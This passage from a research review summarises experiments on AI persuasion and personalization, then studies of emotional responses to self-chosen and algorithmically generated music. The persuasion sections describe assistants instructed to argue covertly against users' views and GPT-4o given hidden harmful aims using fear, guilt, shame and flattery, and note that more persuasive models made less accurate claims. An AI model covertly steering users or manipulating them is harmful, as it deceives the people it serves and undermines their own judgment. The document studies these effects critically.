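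In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

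The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. They put the person's starting opinion and written reasons into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations labelled with those opinions and reasons plus nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. Finally, they trained a second model to choose the candidate reply most likely to persuade that particular person. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment.

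For comparison, a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 pp, so personalization increased that effect by about a twentieth. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 pp, more than five times as much as personalization did. Two techniques built around the listener, moral reframing (restating an argument in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (inviting people to talk through their own experiences), did worse than the plain instruction.

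To see why information worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion, so personalization added as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Conversations were considerably more persuasive than written messages. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further in a chat than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Some of this difference may come from answering each person's particular doubts, which would be a way of tailoring the argument without a profile of the person. But a chat also contains more text and more claims, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

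The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether newer ones would gain more from a profile. The same question is open for the AI-written adverts for Guardian articles.

### Information against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the information account more directly. They instructed newer models to provide information and compared them, across 18,978 conversations, with ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were more persuasive than every group, by 8.2 percentage points over ordinary survey workers and 4.6 over the debaters.

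The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

Focusing on the listener did not help the human persuaders much either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied more on facts.

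The researchers also measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over a control conversation. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

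### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these studies, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with an AI meant to persuade them. By contrast, people use personal assistants over months, mostly for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, and gave everyone four weeks to get used to the new assistant.

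For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant that covertly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

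The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. To illustrate the result, the researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote. The covert campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7 that includes zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points.

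Part of the reason is that the assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the covert group never came across the topic, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. When it did come up, it took up about 54 words of the conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Low exposure does not fully explain the small covert effect, which was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who actually received the argument. Timing may also have helped the open conversation, since people gave their opinions right after it, while a covert mention could be weeks old. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099, among people whose assistant had a chance to raise the subject in the previous 24 hours, but it was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

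The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would presumably lose more of them.

The experiment did not vary how much the assistant knew about people, so it can't measure the gain from personalization. It does suggest that familiarity and repeated contact don't automatically make an assistant influential. The issue was political and the instructions were deliberately restrained, so the result is weaker evidence about assistants that sell things or that people turn to when they are upset.

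### Advice with a hidden aim

Shen and colleagues came closer to that situation. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing or overwork. In four of the six conditions, the AI had a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as making the person depend on it, or beneficial. In half the conditions, it also had a detailed profile of the person. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

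Beliefs moved by almost 16 points on average, counting shifts in either direction. When the aim was harmful, people had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief that served that aim.

The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the person's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change was between 0.38 and 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A typical prediction missed by 14 to 17 points. Giving the models the person's demographics, personality scores, moral values and life goals clearly improved the correlation for only one of the four, from 0.38 to 0.42.

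This is indirect evidence about personalization, because the paper compares how accurately models predicted belief change in each condition, not how far people moved with and without personalized advice. If the profiles revealed what would sway a given person, a model given one should have predicted the shifts better. But a model might have the right facts and fail to use them.

Software designed to spot manipulation was even worse at predicting how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers applied scoring methods from four earlier projects, and all but one of the scores were unrelated to the change. Recognizable tricks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a conversation to change someone's beliefs.

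### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The experiments with the 2024 adverts and those of Xu and colleagues both relied heavily on ratings of persuasiveness. But people's own ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour with the Guardian adverts, and to changes in their opinions in a study by Eder and colleagues. In that study, 1,000 British adults discussed topics such as space exploration with a GPT-5 model that had an extroverted or introverted manner and argued for or against. Matching the model's personality to the person's did not affect how much opinions changed. People rated a model that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but it changed their views less than one that disagreed, which isn't surprising, since a model that agrees has little to change.

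The choice of comparison matters as much. The clearest positive results for tailoring to personality come from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. Compared with a good generic argument from the same model, the gain from personalization was only a fraction of a point in the largest study and was not statistically significant in the debates.

The effect of personalization also varies by topic, which an average can hide. Velez and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which messages picked at random moved opinion on basic income as well as optimized ones did, while opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the messages were tailored to the person. Political experiments also assign the topic, whereas an advertiser can choose which product to mention. If personalized adverts work because they are relevant, a conversation about an assigned topic such as sanctions leaves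 little room to increase relevance.

Finally, most of these samples are too small to detect gains of the size that the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found. With about 77,000 people, its margin of error for personalization was about 0.2 pp. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a similar experiment with 770 people would have a margin of about 2 pp. It would usually fail to detect a true gain of 0.43 pp, and any significant estimate would have to be about five times too large. Because significant results are easier to publish, a literature made up of small studies will tend to exaggerate the effect of personalization.

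### What the systems knew, and what nobody asked

| Study | What the AI had about each person | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| The seven experiments of 2024 | One personality trait or moral outlook, often only as a label | Rated persuasiveness, stated willingness to pay or donate |
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment, politics | Agreement with a proposition |
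| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Starting opinion, written reasons, nine demographic and political facts | Agreement with a statement |
| Shen and colleagues | Demographics, hobbies, job, income, relationship status, personality, values, life goals | Belief, confidence, ratings of the AI |
| Velez and colleagues | Starting opinion, preferences brought from another chatbot | Agreement, ratings of the assistant |

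Shen and colleagues used the most detailed profile, but even that came from a questionnaire. No AI in these experiments had access to a person's diary, private messages, family photographs or any sign of their mood that day. The small gains from personalization therefore apply only to the use of stated attitudes, personality scores and demographics. Knowing that someone lost a parent last month might help an AI choose an effective argument much more than knowing their age and party, but none of these experiments tested that.

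These experiments hardly measured emotion. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest, by asking people in the donation experiment to rate their conversation partner on "emotional activation". The AI scored higher than the canvassers, but it also scored higher on the other six mechanisms, and the researchers suspect that the ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Eder and colleagues asked how warm the model seemed, which measures people's judgment of the model rather than their own feelings. Shen and colleagues gave their AI a list of tactics that included fear, guilt, shame and flattery, and had it record which one it used at each turn. Afterwards they asked people what they believed, how confident they were and whether they trusted the AI, but not whether they had felt afraid, guilty or flattered.

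## Why people respond more strongly to their own music

Music psychologists measure feeling far more directly than persuasion researchers do, by asking listeners what they feel from moment to moment while sensors record pulse, breathing and sweat. Few of their experiments involve AI, but many compare music that matters to a listener with music that doesn't. Self-selected music, which participants bring themselves, usually moves them more than music the researchers pick. The reasons are relevant to AI-generated songs because a new song made for one person has some of the qualities of an old favourite but lacks others.

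The simplest studies compare people's responses to their favourite music with their responses to tracks the researchers chose. If the favourites happen to be faster or louder, the sound alone may explain any difference in response. The swap design deals with this by using each person's favourites as another participant's control music, so that across the whole group the favourites and the controls are the same recordings.

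### Two experiments with swapped favourites

Salimpoor, Benovoy and colleagues (2009), in *The Rewarding Aspects of Music Listening*, advertised for people who get chills from music. Of the 217 who replied, 32 met the criteria, and the researchers could match recordings for 26. Each person rated clips of the other participants' music, and a piece they rated low, preferably one they already knew, served as their control. Pachelbel's Canon in D, for example, gave one participant chills and left another indifferent. While the music played, participants held down buttons to show how much pleasure they felt.

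Sweating, heart rate and breathing rate rose with pleasure. Heart rate was about 8 beats per minute higher during chills than during neutral moments of the same piece. People who were indifferent to a piece showed no significant change on any measure at the moments that gave others chills, so the sound alone could not have caused the response. The statistics overstate the certainty of these results because the analysis treated each three-second stretch of music as a separate observation, even though there were only 26 pairs of listeners.

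Participants also rated how happy or sad each piece made them feel, and how happy or sad they thought the composer meant it to be. The two ratings were correlated for their own music (0.52) but almost unrelated for other people's (0.11). Listeners rated the excitement in other people's favourites 7.4 out of 10, but their own excitement only 5.0. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, reviewed 19 studies and found the same pattern. Felt emotion was usually as strong as or weaker than the emotion people perceived in the music, and the gap was smaller for music they had chosen or liked.

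Mori and Iwanaga (2017), in *Two types of peak emotional responses to music*, compared chills with tears. They analysed 32 Japanese students prone to chills and 34 prone to tears. Each student heard three of their own favourite songs, with lyrics, and three of another participant's. Both groups felt more pleasure with their own songs. Chills came with increased sweating, a sign of arousal. Tears came with slower breathing but a faster heartbeat than at rest, which the researchers interpret as calming during arousal. Listeners found the songs that brought tears sad but enjoyed them.

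Another 18 students, about one in five participants, felt no chills or tears during the experiment, although the songs had moved them before. The researchers left them out of the analysis.

For personalized media, the swap design has the same weakness as comparing matched and mismatched messages, because its control songs are ones that nobody would deliberately send to those listeners. Salimpoor and colleagues chose controls that listeners had rated low, and Mori and Iwanaga avoided each listener's favourite artists. A song that most people like is a fairer comparison. The first experiment in *State-dependent connectivity in auditory-reward networks predicts peak pleasure experiences to music* compared participants' favourites with hits from the previous year's Japanese chart.

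### Eight ways that music can cause emotion

*Music-Evoked Emotions* lists the mechanisms by which the psychologist Patrik Juslin has proposed that music evokes emotion. The right-hand column of the table shows what each mechanism would need from the listener.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it needs from the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Brain stem reflex | A sudden or loud sound causes alertness | Only hearing |
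| Rhythmic entrainment | Pulse or breathing drifts towards the beat | Only hearing |
| Evaluative conditioning | The music has often accompanied something pleasant or unpleasant | Past pairings, even forgotten ones |
| Contagion | The listener catches the emotion that the music expresses | Recognition of that emotion |
| Visual imagery | The music prompts mental pictures | Imagination |
| Episodic memory | The music brings back an event | The event itself |
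| Musical expectancy | The music confirms, delays or breaks a prediction | Knowledge of the style |
| Aesthetic judgment | The listener finds the music beautiful or skilful | Taste |

According to *The CODA Model*, critics object that the list is vague about some mechanisms, especially contagion, and that it mixes everyday emotions with aesthetic ones. The list is still useful for interpreting the swap experiments. Both listeners hear the same loud entry or strong beat, so if only one of them gets chills, the explanation must be something the listener brings to the music.

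### Familiarity, expectation and taste

Familiarity is the simplest explanation, since people know their own favourites well and repeated listening gives conditioning more chances to work. *Longitudinal changes in auditory and reward systems following receptive music-based intervention* reports that, in brain scans of older adults, self-selected, well-liked and highly familiar music activated hearing and reward areas most effectively. But these three qualities tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Familiarity alone also can't be enough, because many of the control pieces in the 2009 experiment were familiar to participants but bored them.

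Research on expectation explains musical pleasure in more detail. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* describes research by Cheung and colleagues, who used machine-learning models to calculate how predictable each of about 80,000 chords in pop songs was. People most enjoyed chords that surprised them when they were fairly sure what was coming, and chords that didn't surprise them when they were unsure. A listener who knows a style can predict more of it, which may be why people prefer styles they grew up with. Surprise less easily explains why someone enjoys a favourite they know by heart. Salimpoor and colleagues accepted only pieces that gave listeners chills that did not fade much with repetition.

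Brain scans link this pleasure to dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal reward. *Play it again, Sam* describes an experiment in which listeners' brains released dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, at the most exciting points of music they loved. One part of the striatum, the caudate, was more involved while people waited for the high point, and another part, the nucleus accumbens, was more involved when it arrived. Drug studies give better evidence that dopamine plays a causal role. According to *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a drug that the body turns into dopamine strengthened people's responses to music, and one that blocks dopamine weakened them.

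The details of how the brain produces musical pleasure are less settled. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* reports scans of 15 people. One type of dopamine receptor responded more to music than to silence, but the size of the response did not correlate with how pleasant people found the music. Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025), in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, also link the pleasure to the brain's natural opioids. *The neurobiology of aesthetic chills* found only seven studies of what happens in the brain during chills.

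Taste may affect people's emotional response to music more than any feature of the sound. *The role of mood and arousal in the effect of background music* cites an experiment in which people's preferred tracks gave them the most joy, while differences in genre, tempo and lyrics had no significant effect. Taste carries over to songs a person has never heard, so a system that knew someone's taste could generate songs to suit it without knowing anything else about them.

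### The feeling of having chosen

Having control over the choice may explain part of the advantage of self-selected music, though Juslin's list omits it. In *Tune out pain*, Howlin, Stapleton and Rooney (2022) separated control from familiarity and taste. They had a composer write a new track and played it to 286 adults who were in pain at the time, mostly from bad backs, headaches and sore joints. Half of them first heard four two-second clips and picked the one they thought would help. All four clips came from the same track, so their choice did not affect what they heard next.

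The researchers conclude that believing one has chosen the music reduces the intensity of pain, though not how unpleasant it is, but the evidence is weak. Their model puts the effect of choice at 14 points on a 100-point scale, but that figure applies to someone who scores zero on a questionnaire about engagement with music, and the lowest possible score is 8. At the average score, the model's estimate is less than 3 points. In the raw averages, pain fell by 10 points among people who thought they had chosen the music and by 9 among the others.

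An earlier laboratory experiment found that people tolerated painfully cold water for longer when they believed they had picked the music. *A scoping review of music-based pain treatment mechanism research* describes the benefit of perceived control as consistent. If this benefit is real, people should also get it when they write the request for a generated song, or when an app offers them four versions of essentially the same song.

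### Memories attached to a song

A song can also move people because of what it reminds them of. Jakubowski and Francini (2022), in *Differential effects of familiarity and emotional expression of musical cues*, played 24 instrumental clips to 100 young British adults and asked them to report any personal memory that came to mind. The 12 clips from well-known songs brought back 7.7 memories on average, compared with 2.8 for the 12 unfamiliar clips. In about 79% of the cases where a well-known song brought back a memory, people said the song had been playing during the event they remembered.

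Familiar music also brought back more positive memories, but how much people liked each clip explained this difference. With liking held constant, familiar music brought back memories that were slightly less positive than those from unfamiliar music.

Songs from a person's youth are especially good at evoking memories. Older people remember a disproportionate number of events from about ages 15 to 30, a pattern psychologists call the reminiscence bump. Martínez-Saez, Ros and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of popular songs from the reminiscence bump as autobiographical memory cues*, cite an experiment with older adults in which about 70% of songs from those years evoked a memory, compared with 44% of other songs. Many people leave home, find a first job and start a family during this period, so there are more memorable events to link with the songs.

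The resulting feeling is often nostalgia, which *Evoking nostalgia by presenting hit-song lists* describes as bittersweet and connected to other people. Loneliness makes people more nostalgic, and nostalgia makes them feel more supported. A lonely person may therefore want such a song more and get more from it.

These memories make it hard to isolate the effect of the music itself. Someone who cries at their wedding song may be crying about the wedding. In *Liking music with and without sadness*, Schubert (2024) calls this a confounding extramusical association. He also warns that people asked to bring sad music they love may guess the purpose and exaggerate both their sadness and their love of the piece. He still used self-selected music, because music chosen by others rarely produces strong emotion. When he asked 50 people to imagine their chosen piece without the sadness, they liked it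 less, and 82% said that the sadness added to their enjoyment.

Salimpoor and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding any piece that had lyrics or that participants associated with an event or period of their lives. Their experiment is good evidence that music can give intense pleasure without lyrics or personal associations, but it leaves out the main elements of a personalized song. Mori and Iwanaga allowed both, and acknowledge that memory and familiarity could have influenced their results.

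### New songs about old events

Listeners have no memories of hearing a newly generated song, and they can't yet anticipate its best moment. But its lyrics can name a listener's wedding, the town and the people who were there. Winnie Anderson-Brown's song set words she had known since childhood to an arrangement she had never heard.

A new song may not need words to evoke a memory. Unfamiliar clips in Jakubowski and Francini's experiment evoked one almost a quarter of the time, although participants were trying to remember something. *What makes music memorable?* suggests that genre may be enough to trigger the association. Style would then help a song like the one for Joan, the 93-year-old with dementia, evoke memories.

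The mood of the music also influences which memories come back. Sad-sounding clips made up a quarter of those Jakubowski and Francini played but brought back half of the negative memories (79 of 157). Someone generating a song could therefore use its sound to push a listener towards painful or happy memories without knowing what they were.

None of these experiments tested a new song about a listener's own past. A good test would need two control groups, with one hearing a song about a stranger's life and the other reading the details of their own lives as plain text. If people cried as often at the text as at a song about their own lives, the memories would be causing the tears and the music adding little.

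### Effects on mood and stress

People say they use music to manage their moods, and one experiment supports this. Groarke and Hogan (2019), in *Listening to self-chosen music regulates induced negative affect*, had 80 adults prepare a speech and then count backwards from 2023 in steps of 17. For the next ten minutes, half listened to music they had chosen for stressful situations and half to a radio documentary about Charles Darwin. Negative mood fell more in the music group, among both younger and older people. But the researchers had chosen the documentary, so the experiment can't separate the effect of music from the effect of choosing.

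The wider evidence is much less clear. *Music listening and stress recovery in healthy individuals* (Adiasto, Beckers and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 experiments on 706 people who had just been through a stressful task. Music improved recovery by an average of 0.15 standard deviations compared with silence or other sounds, but the plausible range was −0.21 to 0.52, so it may have had no effect.

They then compared results by who chose the music. The estimate was 0.34 for self-selected music (range −0.29 to 0.96) and 0.03 for music the researchers chose (−0.33 to 0.45), and neither was distinguishable from zero. A test for differences between the categories was significant, but it included a third category based on a single study, and Adiasto and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. Two 2020 experiments in their data tested both kinds of music. In one, the effect on anxiety was 0.84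 for self-selected music and 0.78 for the researchers' choice. In the other, the effects were 0.09 and −0.39.

Choosing their own music has a much clearer effect on people's pleasure during a song than on how quickly they recover from stress. The pleasure experiments recruited people who already responded strongly to music, while stress studies usually recruit a broader group.

### Music in advertising

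A song can give someone chills without changing what they think or buy. The experiments on chills, memory and stress did not ask people to believe or purchase anything. In a 2013 brain-scan experiment, however, Salimpoor and other researchers let people bid their own money for songs they had never heard, and activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted how much they bid. But they were paying for the music itself, and an advertiser needs the feeling to transfer to something else.

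The best-known evidence that music can influence people's choices is Gerald Gorn's *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior* (1982). Gorn showed students a picture of a pen while playing music he expected them to like or dislike, then let them take a pen in either of two colours. Of those who heard the liked music, 79% took the colour they had seen, compared with 30% of those who heard the disliked music.

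James Kellaris and Anthony Cox ran three experiments to check this. In *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising* (1989), they reported that hearing appealing or unappealing music once did not affect which product people preferred. They suggested that Gorn's students had guessed what he was testing and chosen accordingly. Even if Gorn's result were sound, it would probably exaggerate how much good music helps an advert, because much of the gap could come from disliked music putting people off.

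In both studies, the researchers played the same music to a whole group and tested cheap products. A personalized song would stir stronger feelings for an advertiser to use, but it would also give the listener more reason to resent that use. To find out which matters more, researchers could play the same advert after a song about the listener's own life, a popular hit or silence, and compare what people buy.

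## Music chosen or composed by a machine for one listener

Favourite songs move people through memory, taste and perhaps the sense of having chosen them. Software can try to get a similar response with music the listener did not pick. It can choose existing recordings, as streaming services do, or change a recording during playback, for example by shifting the tempo to match a runner's steps. It can also turn a body signal into notes by fixed rules, such as using the size and length of a person's brain waves to determine the melody. A model trained on music, such as Suno's, can compose something new.

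A closed-loop system measures the listener's response and uses it to change what plays next. Such a system can work by choosing existing songs, and a model can compose a song without measuring anyone. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026), a critical review, explains that choosing and composing may both produce music that suits the listener better, but so does a good choice by the listener. Only a closed loop adds something that fixed music lacks, because it responds to the listener. If closed loops have no effect of their own, music from a machine may do little better than a person's favourite songs.

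### Choosing songs from brain signals

Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025), in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, tested a closed loop designed to give people chills. Each of the 24 participants, mostly young adults, supplied three songs that had given them chills before. They then heard 90 seconds of their own three songs and of three that another participant had supplied, much as in the earlier swap experiments. Earphones with built-in electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Listeners pressed a key whenever they felt a chill and rated their pleasure from 0 to 100 after each song. Their own songs brought an average of 20.7 chills and a pleasure rating of 86, compared with 6.7 chills and a rating of 57 for the other person's songs.

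The researchers then built two models for each listener. One predicted pleasure from the sound of a song and was trained on only those six songs. The other used EEG to distinguish whether the listener was hearing their own songs or someone else's. It was right 73.6% of the time on recordings held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing.

That accuracy is probably too high. The training and test recordings were four-second windows from the same six songs, and neighbouring windows overlapped by half, so the model was often tested on data it had partly seen in training. Listeners also know their own songs better than a stranger's, so the model may have learned to detect recognition as much as pleasure. Both problems would matter most with songs the listener had never heard.

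Next, the first model ranked 7,225 songs from Japan's weekly charts by predicted pleasure and by how much they sounded like the listener's own choices. The software used this ranking to make four playlists of seven songs, with each song again lasting 90 seconds. Two playlists used top-ranked songs to raise pleasure, and two used bottom-ranked songs to reduce it. All four opened with a song from the middle of the ranking, which the researchers left out of the chill counts.

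One playlist in each pair used the closed loop. After every song, the second model estimated the listener's pleasure from the EEG. The software added that estimate to the first model's training data, ranked all the songs again and chose the next one. The other playlist followed the original ranking.

| Playlist | Average chills | Average pleasure rating |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pleasure, with brain updates | 10.50 | 69.5 |
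| Raise pleasure, no updates | 9.50 | 60.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, no updates | 6.25 | 51.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, with brain updates | 4.90 | 49.2 |

These figures cover 20 listeners, because the researchers excluded two who did not respond clearly more to their own songs and two whose EEG data were unusable. Of the six possible comparisons of chills, only the one between the two brain-updated playlists was statistically significant. One of those playlists aimed to raise pleasure and the other to reduce it, so that comparison resembles comparing a matched message with a mismatched one.

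Only a comparison of the two playlists that aimed to raise pleasure isolates the effect of the brain signal. They differed by one chill, which could easily be chance. The gap in pleasure was 9.4 points, with a plausible range from −3.6 to 22.5, so the brain updates may have helped a lot or not at all.

A clear difference between the playlists would also have been hard to interpret, because one was more selective than the other. The brain-updated playlist took each song from the top 72 in the ranking, while the other took its songs from the top 432. Kondoh and colleagues did this to keep the playlists from overlapping and to give both the same number of candidates. A fixed playlist drawn from the top 72 would have been a fairer control.

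Pleasure as estimated from the EEG was reliably higher with brain updates than without, which Kondoh and colleagues take as evidence for the closed loop. However, the system also used these estimates to choose the songs, so the playlist would tend to score well on them whether or not the listener enjoyed it more.

Publicity for the study made claims that the listeners' own reports of chills and pleasure do not support. Keio University's news release *Chill Brain-Music Interface* (2026) said the results "conclusively demonstrated" that the brain-updated playlist was more effective than the others, including the one based on sound alone. Neuroscience News' *Hacking Musical Chills* described a breakthrough that triggers chills on demand. The paper discloses that its authors work for VIE, which makes the earphones.

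Even the best playlist produced only about half as many chills as the listeners' own songs, in twice the listening time. The researchers had cut the listeners' own songs to include the moments that usually gave them chills, which they could not do with the chart songs. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that a closed loop can produce more chills than a listener's favourite songs.

### Choosing songs for nostalgia

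Jin describes a similar system for nostalgia that several of the same researchers built. It drew on popular songs from the 1920s to 2023 and used in-ear EEG to update its recommendations every 20 seconds. Seventeen people aged 70 to 87 and sixteen aged 18 to 47 heard songs the system ranked as most and least nostalgic for them.

Both age groups reported more nostalgia and greater well-being with the most nostalgic songs. Older people also said their memories were more vivid. Younger people's vividness ratings were higher too, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The EEG estimate of nostalgia rose clearly only in the older group, who had more decades of music to look back on.

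The experiment shows that the system could tell nostalgic songs from others. It can't show that the system beats a simpler method, because the comparison was with the songs least likely to evoke nostalgia. A playlist of hits from each person's teens and twenties, which requires only a date of birth, would have been a harder test.

### The evidence from 21 studies

Jin's review covers 21 studies of music that an algorithm had chosen, altered or composed, including the nostalgia experiment but not the chill experiment. It included only studies that measured something besides people's own reports, such as brain activity, heart rate or performance on a task. The median sample was 22 people. Eight studies chose existing music, five altered it during playback, four turned body signals into music by fixed rules, and three used a generative model. One more used AI-generated music but did not clearly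 describe how the music was made.

Nobody has independently replicated any specific finding, and Jin rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for every type of outcome. None of the studies measured participants' expectations, which is a serious gap because people who know that a computer is making music from their brain waves have an obvious reason to expect an effect. Jin also says no study blinded its participants, although the review describes one as single-blind.

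Thirteen of the studies could not separate the algorithm's contribution from the effect of hearing music, often because they compared the music with silence or had no control. The other eight could at least partly separate the two, and all eight favoured the algorithm. Five of these are in the table below.

| What the system did | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced noise over classical music when a brain rhythm called alpha grew stronger | 10 | Same music, with noise that did not follow the listener's brain | Stronger alpha |
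| Composed music to steer emotion, using EEG estimates of the listener's state | 20 | Same generator without the estimates | Closer to the target emotion |
| Turned each person's resting brain waves into music | 70 | Preferred music, or silence | Smaller rise in anxiety under stress |
| Turned brain waves recorded during gaming into music | 75 | Brain waves recorded at rest, ordinary music, or silence | Largest fall in fatigue |
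| Matched the beat to a walker's or runner's steps | 10 to 119 per experiment | Random playlist | More steps in time with the music |

The alpha experiment has the cleanest design, because the two versions differed only in whether the sound responded to the listener's brain activity. It is good evidence that a closed loop can change a brain rhythm, at least in ten people, but that change doesn't show that they felt any different. Short-term memory improved more in those whose alpha had risen, which might be a benefit of the training, or those people might just have been having a better day.

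The emotion-steering experiment is the only one of the 21 to combine a generative model with live brain sensing, so it comes closest to a machine that composes for a listener's changing mood. Its main objective measure was another EEG estimate of emotion, so its result may be circular, as with the chill study.

Jin reports a significant change in anxiety in the brain-wave group but not in the others. This is the most surprising result, because it implies that music made from a person's own brain waves protected them better than music they liked, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between groups. The brain-wave group also had 30 people and the other two had 20 each, so the same change would have been easier to detect there. Nobody heard music made from a stranger's brain waves, so the benefit could have come from the style of the music, which was presumably unfamiliar to everyone,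 rather than from whose brain waves were used.

With samples this small, a modest real effect should sometimes fail to appear, or even point the wrong way by chance, yet all eight results were favourable. As with the small persuasion studies, selective publication may explain part of this pattern.

Studies with more practical outcomes had weaker designs. In one, which had no control group, 19 children with epilepsy listened all night to playlists matched to recordings of their brain activity, and the abnormal spikes typical of epilepsy fell by 28%. Another followed 500 students for 12 weeks and reported a 25% greater reduction in stress than in a non-personalized group, but the programme had several components, so the music may not have been responsible.

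### Composing music to convey an emotion

Suno delivers a finished song, but a closed-loop composer has to change the emotion of the music from moment to moment. In *AffectMachine-Pop*, Agres, Dash and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks are poorly suited to this because they take seconds or minutes to produce a song and give less precise control. The researchers instead built a composer from explicit rules. It takes two numbers, one for how pleasant the music should sound (valence) and one for how energetic (arousal). Arousal sets the tempo, from 36 to 130 beats a minute, as well as the volume and the density of the drums. Valence affects the choice of chords and melody. The numbers could come from a person's heart rate or EEG, but in this test the researchers set them by hand.

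Twenty-four listeners rated 39 excerpts, each about half a minute long. The settings accounted for 93% of the variation in average pleasantness ratings and 86% of the variation in average energy ratings. Averaging removes differences between listeners, so these figures overstate how well the settings would predict one person's rating. The energy setting also affected how pleasant the music seemed, but the pleasantness setting did not affect how energetic it seemed. Music intended to sound unpleasant seemed more pleasant when it was energetic, and music intended to sound very pleasant seemed less pleasant when it was calm.

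All this concerns the emotion people perceive in music. Agres and colleagues left for future work whether their music makes people feel that emotion. As we saw with other people's favourites, listeners can hear strong excitement in music without feeling much of it.

### Generated music against a human producer

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, also asked people about their own feelings. In September 2024, 152 people heard four one-minute instrumental tracks, two meant to be calming and two upbeat. For each type, Suno generated one track and a producer at the wellness-music company Myndstream composed the other from the same brief.

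Listeners felt equally relaxed after both calm tracks. The producer's upbeat track made them feel more energetic than Suno's, except in a group misinformed about which was which. When asked which track in each pair better conveyed the intended emotion, people chose the producer's 59% of the time and Suno's 34%. Their preferences were more evenly split, with 51% for Suno's and 43% for the producer's.

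The experiment is too limited to settle how well AI composes, because it compared only two pairs of tracks, one of the two researchers works for the company that made the human tracks, and Suno generated each of its tracks in a single attempt. Suno has also released much stronger models since. The more lasting finding is that people often preferred a track they thought was less effective. Of those who preferred the AI track in a pair, only 55% also judged it more effective, compared with 89% of those who preferred the human track. A service that tunes its music by counting likes may therefore become less effective at producing the intended emotion.

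### Telling listeners that AI made the music

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri also varied how the tracks were labeled. One group saw correct labels, one saw swapped labels and one saw none. With correct labels, 41% preferred Suno's calm track and 37% preferred its upbeat one. With swapped labels, which made Suno's music appear human-made, the figures were 72% and 50%. The labels did not significantly change which track people judged more effective.

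The people who saw no labels had to guess who made each track, and about 80% thought the producer's calm track was AI. Of the 34 people who preferred Suno's calm track, 32 believed a person had made it. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri take this to mean that people preferred what they believed was human, but listeners may also have assumed that whichever track they liked better was the human one. The labelled groups are better evidence because what each person was told was assigned at random. When the researchers revealed the swap, 29 of 50 people stood by their original judgments and 17 changed their minds.

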